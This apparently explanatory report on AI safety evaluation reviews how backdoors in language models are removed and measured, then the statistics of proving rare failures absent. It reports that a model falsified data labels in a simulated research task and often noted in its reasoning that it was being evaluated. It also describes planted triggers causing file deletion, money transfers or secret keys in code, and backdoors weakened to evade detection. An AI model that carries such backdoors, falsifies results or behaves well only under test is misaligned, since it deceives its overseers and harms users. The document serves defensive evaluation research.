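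Bouger and colleagues then trained each model to ignore one trigger and tested all eight. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on ordinary text without triggers left the backdoors intact, so further training alone does not explain the suppression. In the Gaperon family of models, the developers had planted the French and German backdoors during the original training on large amounts of text. Removing either one removed the other, so the effect is not limited to backdoors added at the end of training.

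The fixed sentences were the exception and still appeared nearly 100% of the time after the backdoors from the other groups were removed. An average over all eight backdoors would have hidden this.

To explain the difference, Bouger and colleagues compared how each removal changed the model's internal activity. Removing one backdoor also tended to remove another when it changed the model in much the same way as removing the other directly. As the changes became more alike, the second backdoor's ASR stayed high up to a threshold and then dropped sharply. Two models with an ASR near 100% can therefore be at very different distances from the threshold. The same may be true of two models near 0%, and further training might bring the behavior back more easily in one than in the other.

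All eight triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any three rare words in the middle of a text. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues tested triggers of different forms in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). The backdoors unknown to the defender made models comply with harmful requests when triggered by a random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. The defender planted a backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic" and then removed it. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the unknown backdoors' ASRs fell from 55–93% to 0–7%.

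The worst of the nine results was 7%, so the low average in this experiment does not hide a large failure. An older defense, BEEAR, was much less consistent on one of the same models, leaving an ASR of 8% for the random string, 16% for sentence structure and 59% for Shakespearean style.

The method of Iwahana and colleagues requires the defender to know what the attacker wants the model to do. When the defender's backdoor made the model insult the user, removing it did not reliably remove a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues had more success across different actions, but all their backdoors made the model announce a trigger and then carry out a preset task. Transferring money and deleting a file may have been two versions of one behavior inside the model, and an attacker could use a backdoor that doesn't follow that pattern.

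### Reworded answers

The ASR also depends on how narrowly the tester defines the unwanted behavior. In 2026 a researcher repeated earlier experiments on two ways of removing a backdoor by altering a model's internal calculations, using versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 with about 7 billion parameters each. When a prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", the models answered any question with "I am sorry. I cannot help with that". The original test counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained that exact text.

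One method subtracts a pattern associated with the backdoor from the model's internal activity. By the original test, this reduced attack success by 95% in Llama 2 and 75% in Qwen 2.5. But many of the answers that no longer counted as successful attacks were still refusals. At the layer where the method gave Llama 2 its lowest attack success rate, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that."

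The researcher therefore had another language model sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and defined a behavioral ASR:

behavioral ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger).

The behavioral ASR is 0% if the model answers triggered prompts as well as ordinary ones, and 100% if it never gives a good answer to a triggered prompt.

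| | Llama 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers expected | 65.6% | 73.8% |
| Good answers after removal | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| Behavioral ASR after removal | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Reduction by the original test | 95% | 75% |
| Reduction in behavioral ASR | 46% | 28% |

Even the 46% reduction is a best case, because it comes from the layer that produced the most good answers. At the layer with the lowest original ASR, good answers were about a tenth as common, so behavioral ASR would fall by only about 5%. Someone who chose the layer by its original ASR would have picked one of the worse layers.

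The second method switches off the parts of the model most involved in the backdoor. The backdoor's apparent success rate in Llama 2 fell from about 30% to 1%, because the model had mostly changed "I am sorry" to "We are sorry".

These results cover only two small, older models and one backdoor with a fixed answer, which is unusually easy to miss by rewording. The behavioral measure also counts every loss of quality as a successful attack, including errors the removal method caused by damaging the model. The 46% therefore measures how far the model returned to normal, and the backdoor may have weakened by more.

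The better measure depends on what harm the owner wants to prevent. If a backdoor makes an assistant useless, the share of good answers is close to the right measure. But when the backdoor makes an agent delete files, an agent that now responds to the trigger with a clumsy but harmless answer is much safer than before. The tester still has to count any file deleted by any command, because checking for one particular deletion would repeat the mistake of searching for one exact sentence.

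### Other triggers for the same behavior

A defense can stop the original trigger from causing a behavior while other triggers can still cause it. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied this in image classifiers, which are much simpler than language models. They planted backdoors that made a classifier give a chosen wrong label, then applied published repair methods.

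After most of the repairs, the original trigger worked about as often as chance, but other triggers that looked different from it still worked. The paper's introduction reports success rates above 90% for these other triggers, though its detailed results for two of the repair methods are lower, at 74% to 87% and 63% to 85%. Even so, a tester who used only the original trigger would have judged both repairs almost completely successful.

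It is less clear how many of these failures were due to the planted backdoor. Slight changes to an image can also fool ordinary classifiers, and Abad and colleagues did not run the same search on classifiers that had never contained a backdoor. Some of the new triggers may therefore have exploited weaknesses that the classifiers would have had anyway. The distinction may not matter much to the classifier's owner, but it matters for judging whether the repair failed.

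Language models may have the same problem, since fragments of a trigger sometimes activated the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. A defense that taught a model to ignore only the full trigger might leave some fragments able to activate the backdoor.

A low attack success rate can even be deliberate. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) found that the supplier of an image classifier can weaken a backdoor enough that it escapes several detection methods but remains useful.

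### Removal when the trigger is known

Removing a backdoor should be easier for a defender who knows the trigger, perhaps from a method that searches for unknown ones. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, developed a method for this situation called NEEDLE, which edits the model's weights without further training. It has three main steps:

- Run the model with and without the trigger, and use the average difference in its internal activity to find a "backdoor direction".
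- Edit the weights in the middle and later layers so that they no longer add anything in that direction.
- Adjust the edits to preserve four other directions associated with refusing harmful requests.

The third step is necessary because the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions for refusal. In one test, removing the backdoor without this step raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the full method.

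Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The three planted behaviors were insulting the user, refusing an ordinary request and inserting a secret key into computer code. Each had two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and one by a statement of the current year. The table compares NEEDLE with overwrite training, in which the defender adds the trigger to ordinary prompts and trains the model to answer them normally. The figures are attack success rates after each defense. Almost all were close to 100% beforehand.

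| Behavior and trigger | NEEDLE, Gemma | Overwrite, Gemma | NEEDLE, Qwen | Overwrite, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, word | 3.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Insult, year | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Refusal, word | 0.0% | 0.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusal, year | 6.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Code, word | 0.0% | 84.0% | 0.0% | 85.5% |
| Code, year | 0.0% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| Mean | 1.7% | 29.4% | 5.0% | 29.6% |

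NEEDLE has a better mean and worst case than overwrite training. Its mean attack success rate for Qwen is 5.0%, but the rate for one backdoor is 15.5%, probably because the planted behavior was itself a refusal and the method is designed to preserve refusals. Overwrite training resembles Defense A, since it nearly eliminated four of the six backdoors in each model and barely affected the other two.

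This is probably because the code backdoor acted only when the prompt both contained the trigger and asked for code. Overwrite training used general prompts, most of which presumably did not ask for code, so the model already answered them normally and had little to unlearn. Ordinary safety training failed in the Sleeper Agents experiment for much the same reason. NEEDLE had an advantage here because Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to find the backdoor direction for these attacks. Overwrite training might have done much better with the same prompts.

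A defender who knows the trigger phrase may therefore also need to know the circumstances in which it works. Kim and colleagues did not test whether later training could restore a removed backdoor. They also measured ASR only for the known triggers, so they would not have detected the kind of failure that Abad and colleagues found in image classifiers.

### From small planted models to large ones

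Most of the language models in these experiments have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use. Even so, one small model that has a low ASR for its original action but transfers money in response to the same trigger is enough to show that a low ASR does not guarantee the backdoor is gone. The successful removals also show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding its trigger.

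The percentages are much less likely to carry over. The 56% erased by Huang and colleagues' first step depends on their choice of triggers, actions, training examples and learning rate, and it comes from one model in one test environment. A larger model's behaviors might be more separate, so removing one would affect the others less. Or the larger model might generalize better from one removal to the next. These experiments give little reason to favor either possibility.

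Real attackers may also be harder to defend against. Bouger and colleagues point out that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual internal changes, so that removing other backdoors would not affect it. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed against their defense. The adaptive attacks on jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses showed that success rates from fixed tests can change dramatically once an attacker responds to the defense.

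Hidden behaviors that arise in training without anyone planting them resemble the behaviors in these experiments even less. Matsuoka notes that the Sleeper Agents experiment does not show that released models become deceptive on their own, or how common malicious releases are. A behavior that nobody planted might depend on a broad judgment, such as whether the model is under test, instead of a phrase or a place name. It would also have no known trigger, so the model's owner could not measure an ASR before and after a defense and would have only a series of tests in which nothing went wrong.

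## How much a finite number of tests can show about rare failures

A test result is clean if the tester saw no failures. For a hidden behavior with no known trigger, a clean result is often the best evidence testing can provide, and AI companies now report some from large tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which the model redid the last step of 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor rated each run for misbehavior on a scale from 0 to 4. No run reached level 4, which is for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan.

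A test that finds no failures cannot show that the failure rate is zero. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) discuss a coding model that typically produces no failures in 2,000 tries, and point out that "zero is not a rate". But the 2,000 tries do put an upper limit on the rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose each test fails independently with probability p. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

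(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, the limit is close to 3/n when n is large. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication use it for samples of more than 30 patients.

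| Clean tests | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 54,218 | 0.0055% | 0.0055% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. At that rate, ten million similar requests would produce about 57,000 failures.

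The limit covers only failures that the judge detects. If OpenAI's monitor detected only half of all level-4 actions, the limit for the 54,218 tasks would double to 0.011%.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for stating those beliefs openly, because supposedly neutral starting points give conflicting answers. For example, a tester who first considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely should expect a rate of 0.19% after 520 clean tests. The Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, gives 0.10%. Calculating expected harm from the upper limit of 0.57% gives a figure three to six times as high as using these expected rates.

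### Limits for twenty families

Suppose a tester makes 50 attempts with each of twenty attack families, and all 1,000 fail. The upper limit on the average attack success rate is 0.30%, but the limit for any one family chosen in advance is 5.8%. The two figures are compatible, because a single family with a rate of 6% would raise the average by only 0.3 percentage points.

A limit that holds for all twenty families at once has to be higher still. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, the tester can allow each family a twentieth of that, or 0.25%. The limit for every family is then

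1 − 0.0025^(1/50) ≈ 11.3%.

Getting it below 1% would take 597 clean attempts with each family, or nearly 12,000 in all.

Small samples can also make a uniform defense look uneven. Under Defense B, the chance that all 50 attempts with a given family fail is 0.955^50, or about 10%, so about two of the twenty families would appear fully blocked. For a backdoor that never succeeded in Huang and colleagues' 16 banking tests, the upper limit on the success rate is 17%.

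### How much a clean result should change the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model is unsafe and fails at rate p. Under the other, it fails at an acceptable rate of r × p, where r is usually one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable:

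Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − r × p)]^n.

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds. If Λ is 1, the result provides no evidence either way.

The same number of clean tests is weaker evidence of safety when the failure is rarer. Suppose a model passes 520 tests without a failure and was equally likely beforehand to be unsafe or acceptable. If an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5%, Λ is 0.073, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

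If a decision requires a likelihood ratio of τ or less, the number of clean tests needed is approximately

n ≈ −ln τ / [p × (1 − r)].

Kaur also turns this formula around. If nobody can afford more than N tests, there is a boundary rate,

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N × (1 − r)],

below which no affordable number of clean tests is enough. With N = 100,000 and τ = 0.5, the boundary is about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000 tests. For rarer failures, even 100,000 clean tests would not halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur calls the most that a single result can shift the odds within a given budget its "evidential ceiling".

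The budget of 100,000 is an assumption and may be too low. Reichherzer and colleagues note that OpenAI used that many prompts in 2024 to check an earlier model, o1, for deception. But ten times as many tests would only lower the boundary by a factor of ten. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic failure is rarer than the boundary, because nobody has reliable estimates of those rates.

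By the same calculation, benchmarks can provide useful evidence about common failures. At an unsafe rate of 1%, 138 clean tests halve the odds, 458 cut them to a tenth and 915 cut them to a hundredth. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and argues that a company with a clean result on AdvBench could claim more about common harms than companies usually do in system cards.

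Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure and finds that, for 520 tests, the clean result is the stronger evidence when the unsafe rate is above 0.13%. At an unsafe rate of 1%, a clean result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by about 14, and a single failure still divides them by about 7. The unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times and the acceptable one about three, so one failure is fewer than expected from either. For a catastrophic behavior, one reproducible failure also shows that the model is capable of it, while no number of clean results can settle whether it is.

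### False certification

The false-certification probability, (1 − p)^n, is the chance that a model with failure rate p passes all n independent tests. Kaur calculates it for test sets of different sizes.

| True failure rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
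| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

These figures show how easily an unsafe model could pass. The probability that a model with a clean result is unsafe would again depend on the odds before testing.

Kaur audited eight published test sets with between 250 and 2,100 items. To keep the chance of falsely certifying a model below 5%, a tester needs 299 items if the model fails 1% of the time and 2,995 if it fails 0.1% of the time. Seven of the eight sets have at least 299 items, but none has 2,995. The audit mainly compares the sets' sizes with those needed at assumed failure rates, since some of the sets measure other things, such as needless refusals.

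Measuring the effect of a defense takes more data than putting an upper bound on a single model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each version of the model. With the eight test sets, that chance ranges from 15% to 59%. A developer who halves a low attack success rate will therefore often be unable to show the improvement, and an apparent halving on one of these test sets may be noise.

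### Setting the threshold by the cost of error

The required likelihood ratio should depend on the cost of a mistake. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and let O be the odds before testing that the model is unsafe. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if the odds after testing are at most 1/L. Testing multiplies the odds by Λ, so a clean result justifies release if

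Λ ≤ 1 / (L × O).

If an unsafe release would be a hundred times as bad as a delay and the odds start out even, Λ has to be 0.01 or lower. Reaching that threshold takes 915 clean tests at an unsafe rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

The number of tests needed grows much faster with the rarity of a failure than with L. Increasing L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number, while a failure that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many tests. With L at 10,000 and an unsafe rate of 0.001%, the tester would need about 1.8 million tests with no unsafe result.

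The number of clean tests needed also depends on the starting odds. At a failure rate of 1%, someone who begins with odds of one to nine that the model is unsafe needs 478 clean tests instead of 915. Two people who agree about how bad each kind of mistake would be can therefore disagree about whether the same set of tests was large enough.

### Campaigns and positive controls

Skilled red teamers rarely work through a fixed list of prompts. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and chooses each one based on the previous answers, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. The attempts are not independent, and they may all miss the same weakness. A second trial requires a fresh start, with a different person or random seed and no shared notes.

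One campaign can still be worth thousands of fixed prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a failed campaign is

Λ = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, these chances are 90% and 10%, so one failed campaign divides the odds by nine. The same reduction from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 clean results at an unsafe rate of 0.1%. If the chances are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns together divide the odds by only 7.6. If both are 90%, a failed campaign provides no evidence.

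An attack's success rate against unsafe models estimates only q₁. Its success rate against acceptable models, q₀, can be high because the judge flags harmless answers or because the attack gets mildly objectionable output from any model. An attack that succeeds against half of unsafe models and no acceptable ones is a better test than one that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. A failure of the first attack halves the odds that the model is unsafe, while a failure of the second lowers them by a third.

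Measuring q₁ requires positive controls, which are models known to have the behavior. Suppose a team plants backdoors in 20 models and its search finds 18 of them. The estimate of q₁ is 90%, but with so few controls the 95% lower confidence limit is 72%. If the search never raises false alarms, a failed search divides the odds that a model has the behavior by ten if q₁ is 90%, and by about 3.5 if it is 72%. The planted backdoors may also be easier to find than a real one.

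If a model can recognize tests, running more of them can provide only limited evidence that it is safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an unsafe model would recognize every test and behave well throughout. An unsafe model then has at least a 20% chance of passing every test, however many the team runs, so a clean result can reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by at most a factor of five. Kaur makes a general version of this argument, in which every result depends on the model's single decision to behave well under test.

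The GPT-6 Astra system card includes tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Partly for that reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence that the model was or wasn't aligned.

### Prompts that resemble each other

All of the limits above assume independent tests, but people often write many test prompts from a few templates, much like the reworded scenarios in Gao and colleagues' benchmark. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

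n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group.

For example, if a tester writes ten prompts from each of 52 templates and ρ is 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 520 / 1.9, or about 274, independent prompts. The upper limit after a clean result rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. This is an approximation. For published limits, Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the grouping directly.

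The loss can be larger in practice. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues grouped security-test prompts by meaning in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) and found that the usual methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), counting every rewording and repeated answer separately would have inflated the sample more than a hundredfold.

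Sampling several answers per prompt can also make it unclear what a rate measures. Kaur's example is a 2023 report in which Anthropic sampled five answers from Claude 2 for each of 328 prompts. Four prompts produced at least one answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal, so the share of such prompts is 4 out of 328, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of harmful answers matters more to users, but it is unknown because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

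Repeating the same prompts is even less useful for finding hidden behaviors. A tester who draws 100 answers to each of 100 prompts has 10,000 answers but only 100 chances to include the trigger. If none of the prompts contains it, drawing more answers to them won't reveal the behavior.

### What to report with a clean result

Kaur proposes a template of about twenty items for each category of harm. The main ones are:

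- the unit that counts as one trial, such as a prompt or a campaign;
- the exact numbers of trials and failures, and the number of answers per prompt;
- the correlation within groups of similar prompts, and an upper limit that allows for it;
- the success rate of the method against a positive control, and an estimate or limit for its rate against an acceptable model;
- the likelihood ratio, and the threshold with the costs and starting odds behind it;
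- the success rate of attack families that the developers did not use in training;
- whether the failure may be too rare for any affordable test.

If the failure may be that rare, Kaur recommends saying so and naming the other evidence that the company relies on.

Most of this takes little extra work, because the tester already has the counts. Yet Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of failures and trials in nine reports that AI companies published between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra does better in places. For the simulated coding tasks, it shows that 34 of 54,218 runs reached level 3 or higher and none reached level 4.

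### Triggers that tests rarely contain

For a hidden behavior, the failure rate in a test is the share of inputs that contain the trigger, multiplied by how often the trigger works. Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 test inputs and works 90% of the time. Each test then has a 0.009% chance of revealing the behavior, and the chance that 2,100 tests all miss it is

(1 − 0.00009)^2100 ≈ 83%.

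The tester would correctly report an upper limit of 0.14%, since the average failure rate is far below that. But anyone who uses the trigger will still succeed nine times in ten.

Here the model either has the behavior or does not, so the acceptable rate is zero and the likelihood ratio equals the 83%. A tester who began with even odds should still think there is a 45% chance that the behavior is present. It would take about 33,300 clean tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. With 54,218 tests, as in OpenAI's simulation, the chance of missing it would be under 1%, so a test of that size can find moderately rare triggers. If the trigger occurs in one of every million inputs, a test of the same size will miss it 95% of the time.

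A secret phrase can be rarer than any of these. If a tester tried a billion random four-token strings, the chance that one of them would be Khilar's four-token trigger is about one in six billion. The search might be much easier if parts of the phrase also set off the behavior, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found in some models. If any one of the four tokens set it off half the time, a tester would need only about 6,000 random strings on average. But someone who plants a backdoor can train the model to ignore partial triggers.

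Some triggers never appear in a test. If a behavior begins on January 1, 2027, a tester who runs every test in 2026 without changing the date will get a clean result, and every use of the model from that day on may fail. Kaur argues formally that without some assumption linking the test inputs to real use, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

One such assumption is that no input is more than c times as common in use as in the tests. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the rate in the tests. After 520 clean tests, a c of 20 limits the failure rate in use to 11.5%. The dual form of expected shortfall limits attackers in the same way. No useful value of c exists for an attacker who knows a secret phrase.

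The assumption can also fail for ordinary requests. Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble a sample of real conversations. Prompts that test attacks may reasonably differ from ordinary conversations, since attackers' requests are unusual too, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

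Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that a small difference in conditions can greatly change the failure rate. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and the model falsified nothing. The second set puts an upper limit of 0.015% on the falsification rate, less than a tenth of the rate in the first. That limit is valid for the prompts in the second set, but someone who applied it to the prompts in the first would have greatly underestimated the risk.

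### The limits of testing in software engineering

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets it fails about once in ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

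By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3 × N tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system can be expected to fail less than once in its next N uses. If a language model handles 100 million requests a day, showing that it can be expected to fail less than once a year would take about 110 billion tests without a failure.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a company can test many copies faster than people would use them. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that fast testing helps when real use is slow. For a system that receives one input a month, they calculate a test time of only 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. Unlike a public chatbot, a model that a small team uses for a few important decisions may be close to this case, provided that the tests resemble those decisions.

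Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. The first is to fix each failure as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure rate per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. AI developers who repeatedly find failures and train them away face the same slowdown, because each remaining failure takes longer to find.

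The second shortcut is to combine several programs written by different teams, so that the others outvote one program's errors. Two programs that each fail once in a million inputs will almost never fail together if their failures are independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs written by different teams on a million inputs, and the programs failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testers also can't easily confirm independence for very reliable programs. In one example, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, even though the joint failure rate is a thousand times higher than independence implies. Multiplying the failure rates of separate AI safeguards can likewise underestimate how often they fail together, and Alotaibi and Ahmed broke their combined safeguards more often than their separate tests implied.

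According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that it can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation also applies to methods that forecast rare failures from more common ones, such as the method of Reichherzer and colleagues.

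### Estimating failures nobody has seen

When a test does reveal failures, how often each kind has appeared is evidence about those still undiscovered. If most kinds have appeared many times, the tester has probably found the common ones, but if many have appeared only once, there are probably more to find.

Alan Turing turned this idea into an estimate while working to break the Enigma code in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) recounts, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose n independent observations each belong to some class, and s classes appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen class is

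s / n.

To see why it works, let pᵢ be the probability of class i. The chance that class i appears exactly once in n observations is n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), so the expected value of s/n is Σᵢ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). The expected total probability of the classes still unseen is Σᵢ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^n. The first sum is never smaller than the second, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) cites a proof that they differ by at most 1/n.

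Suppose a company records 10,000 sessions with a model and finds 40 failures of twelve kinds. Five kinds appear once, two appear twice and the rest appear more often. If "no failure" counts as another class, the estimated chance that the next session reveals a new kind of failure is 5 / 10,000, or 0.05%. The error formula of Rajaraman and colleagues gives a typical error of about 0.03 percentage points.

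Guarantees that hold for any distribution are much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates one by McAllester and Ortiz. With 95% confidence, the true value lies within

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n)

of the estimate. For 10,000 sessions, the margin is 5.1 percentage points, about a hundred times the estimate itself. The method also gives an estimate of zero after a completely clean result, because no class of failure has appeared once. In that case, the rule of three is more informative.

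*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same ratio, s/n, to the decision to release software. The paper calls s/n an upper bound because it is, on average, at least as large as the true chance of meeting an undiscovered defect, but it can be too low in any one sample. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, yet the estimate was at least as large as the true value in only 53% of samples. A company that wants a reliable limit has to add a margin for sampling error.

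The observations also have to be real encounters by users. A public list of bugs is unsuitable because people often report a defect only once, however many users have encountered it. In fuzzing, where a program feeds random inputs to software, the same ratio instead estimates the chance that the next random input will reveal something new. Results from an automated red team can likewise help its operators decide whether to keep searching, but they don't show what users will encounter.

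Each estimate applies only to the version of the software that was tested. If developers train a model to remove the failures they found, they need new observations, especially since removing one backdoor can reroute another. The estimate also counts a spelling mistake and a deleted database equally. Above all, it is valid only if future users resemble past ones, so it does not cover someone who waits until after release to use a secret trigger.

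## Whether rare failures can be forecast from smaller tests

A model can refuse two prompts in a test even though it would answer one harmfully once in a thousand tries and the other once in a trillion. Neither refusal counts as a failure, but the prompts' elicitation probabilities, meaning their chances of producing a harmful answer, differ by a factor of a billion. Testers can therefore measure differences in these probabilities even when they observe no failures.

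In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used elicitation probabilities to forecast failures among up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Researchers have since found more efficient ways to measure these probabilities, but also cases in which the forecasts are far too low.

### A line through the ten highest scores

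Most of the risk in a large number of queries comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities. Write Q(n) for the probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of Q(100) and Q(1,000), but the tester has to extrapolate to reach Q(100,000). Jones and colleagues do this in four steps:

- Measure the elicitation probability p of each tested query.
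- Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
- Take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each, the share S of all queries that would score higher. Among 1,000 queries, the share is about one in 1,000 for the highest score and one in 100 for the tenth.
- Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten points, and extend it to S = 1/n.

The forecast score is −(log n + b) / a, which converts back into a probability.

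The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three kinds of distribution. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of draws above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises, so the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow this pattern, and their main evidence is that the line often fits.

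The line means that log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the hypothetical example below, the exponent halves at each step.

| One query in | Elicitation probability | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% (10⁻⁸) | −2.91 | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (10⁻⁴) | −2.22 | test |
| 10,000 | 1% | −1.53 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | −0.83 | forecast |
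| 1,000,000 | 32% | −0.14 | forecast |

If the tester drew only one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, the chance of a clean result would be more than 99%. Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. In the example it is about 10% for 100,000 queries.
- behavior frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. The share above 10% is one in 100,000.
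- aggregate risk, the chance that n queries, answered once each, produce the behavior at least once. This is 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ), or about 44% for 100,000 queries.

The aggregate risk is well above the worst-query risk because many queries with small probabilities add up.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each. For every query, the team calculated the probability that a model would give a particular harmful sentence, or the key word in it. This takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which gave ordinary queries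 as much influence as the highest-scoring ones.

The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

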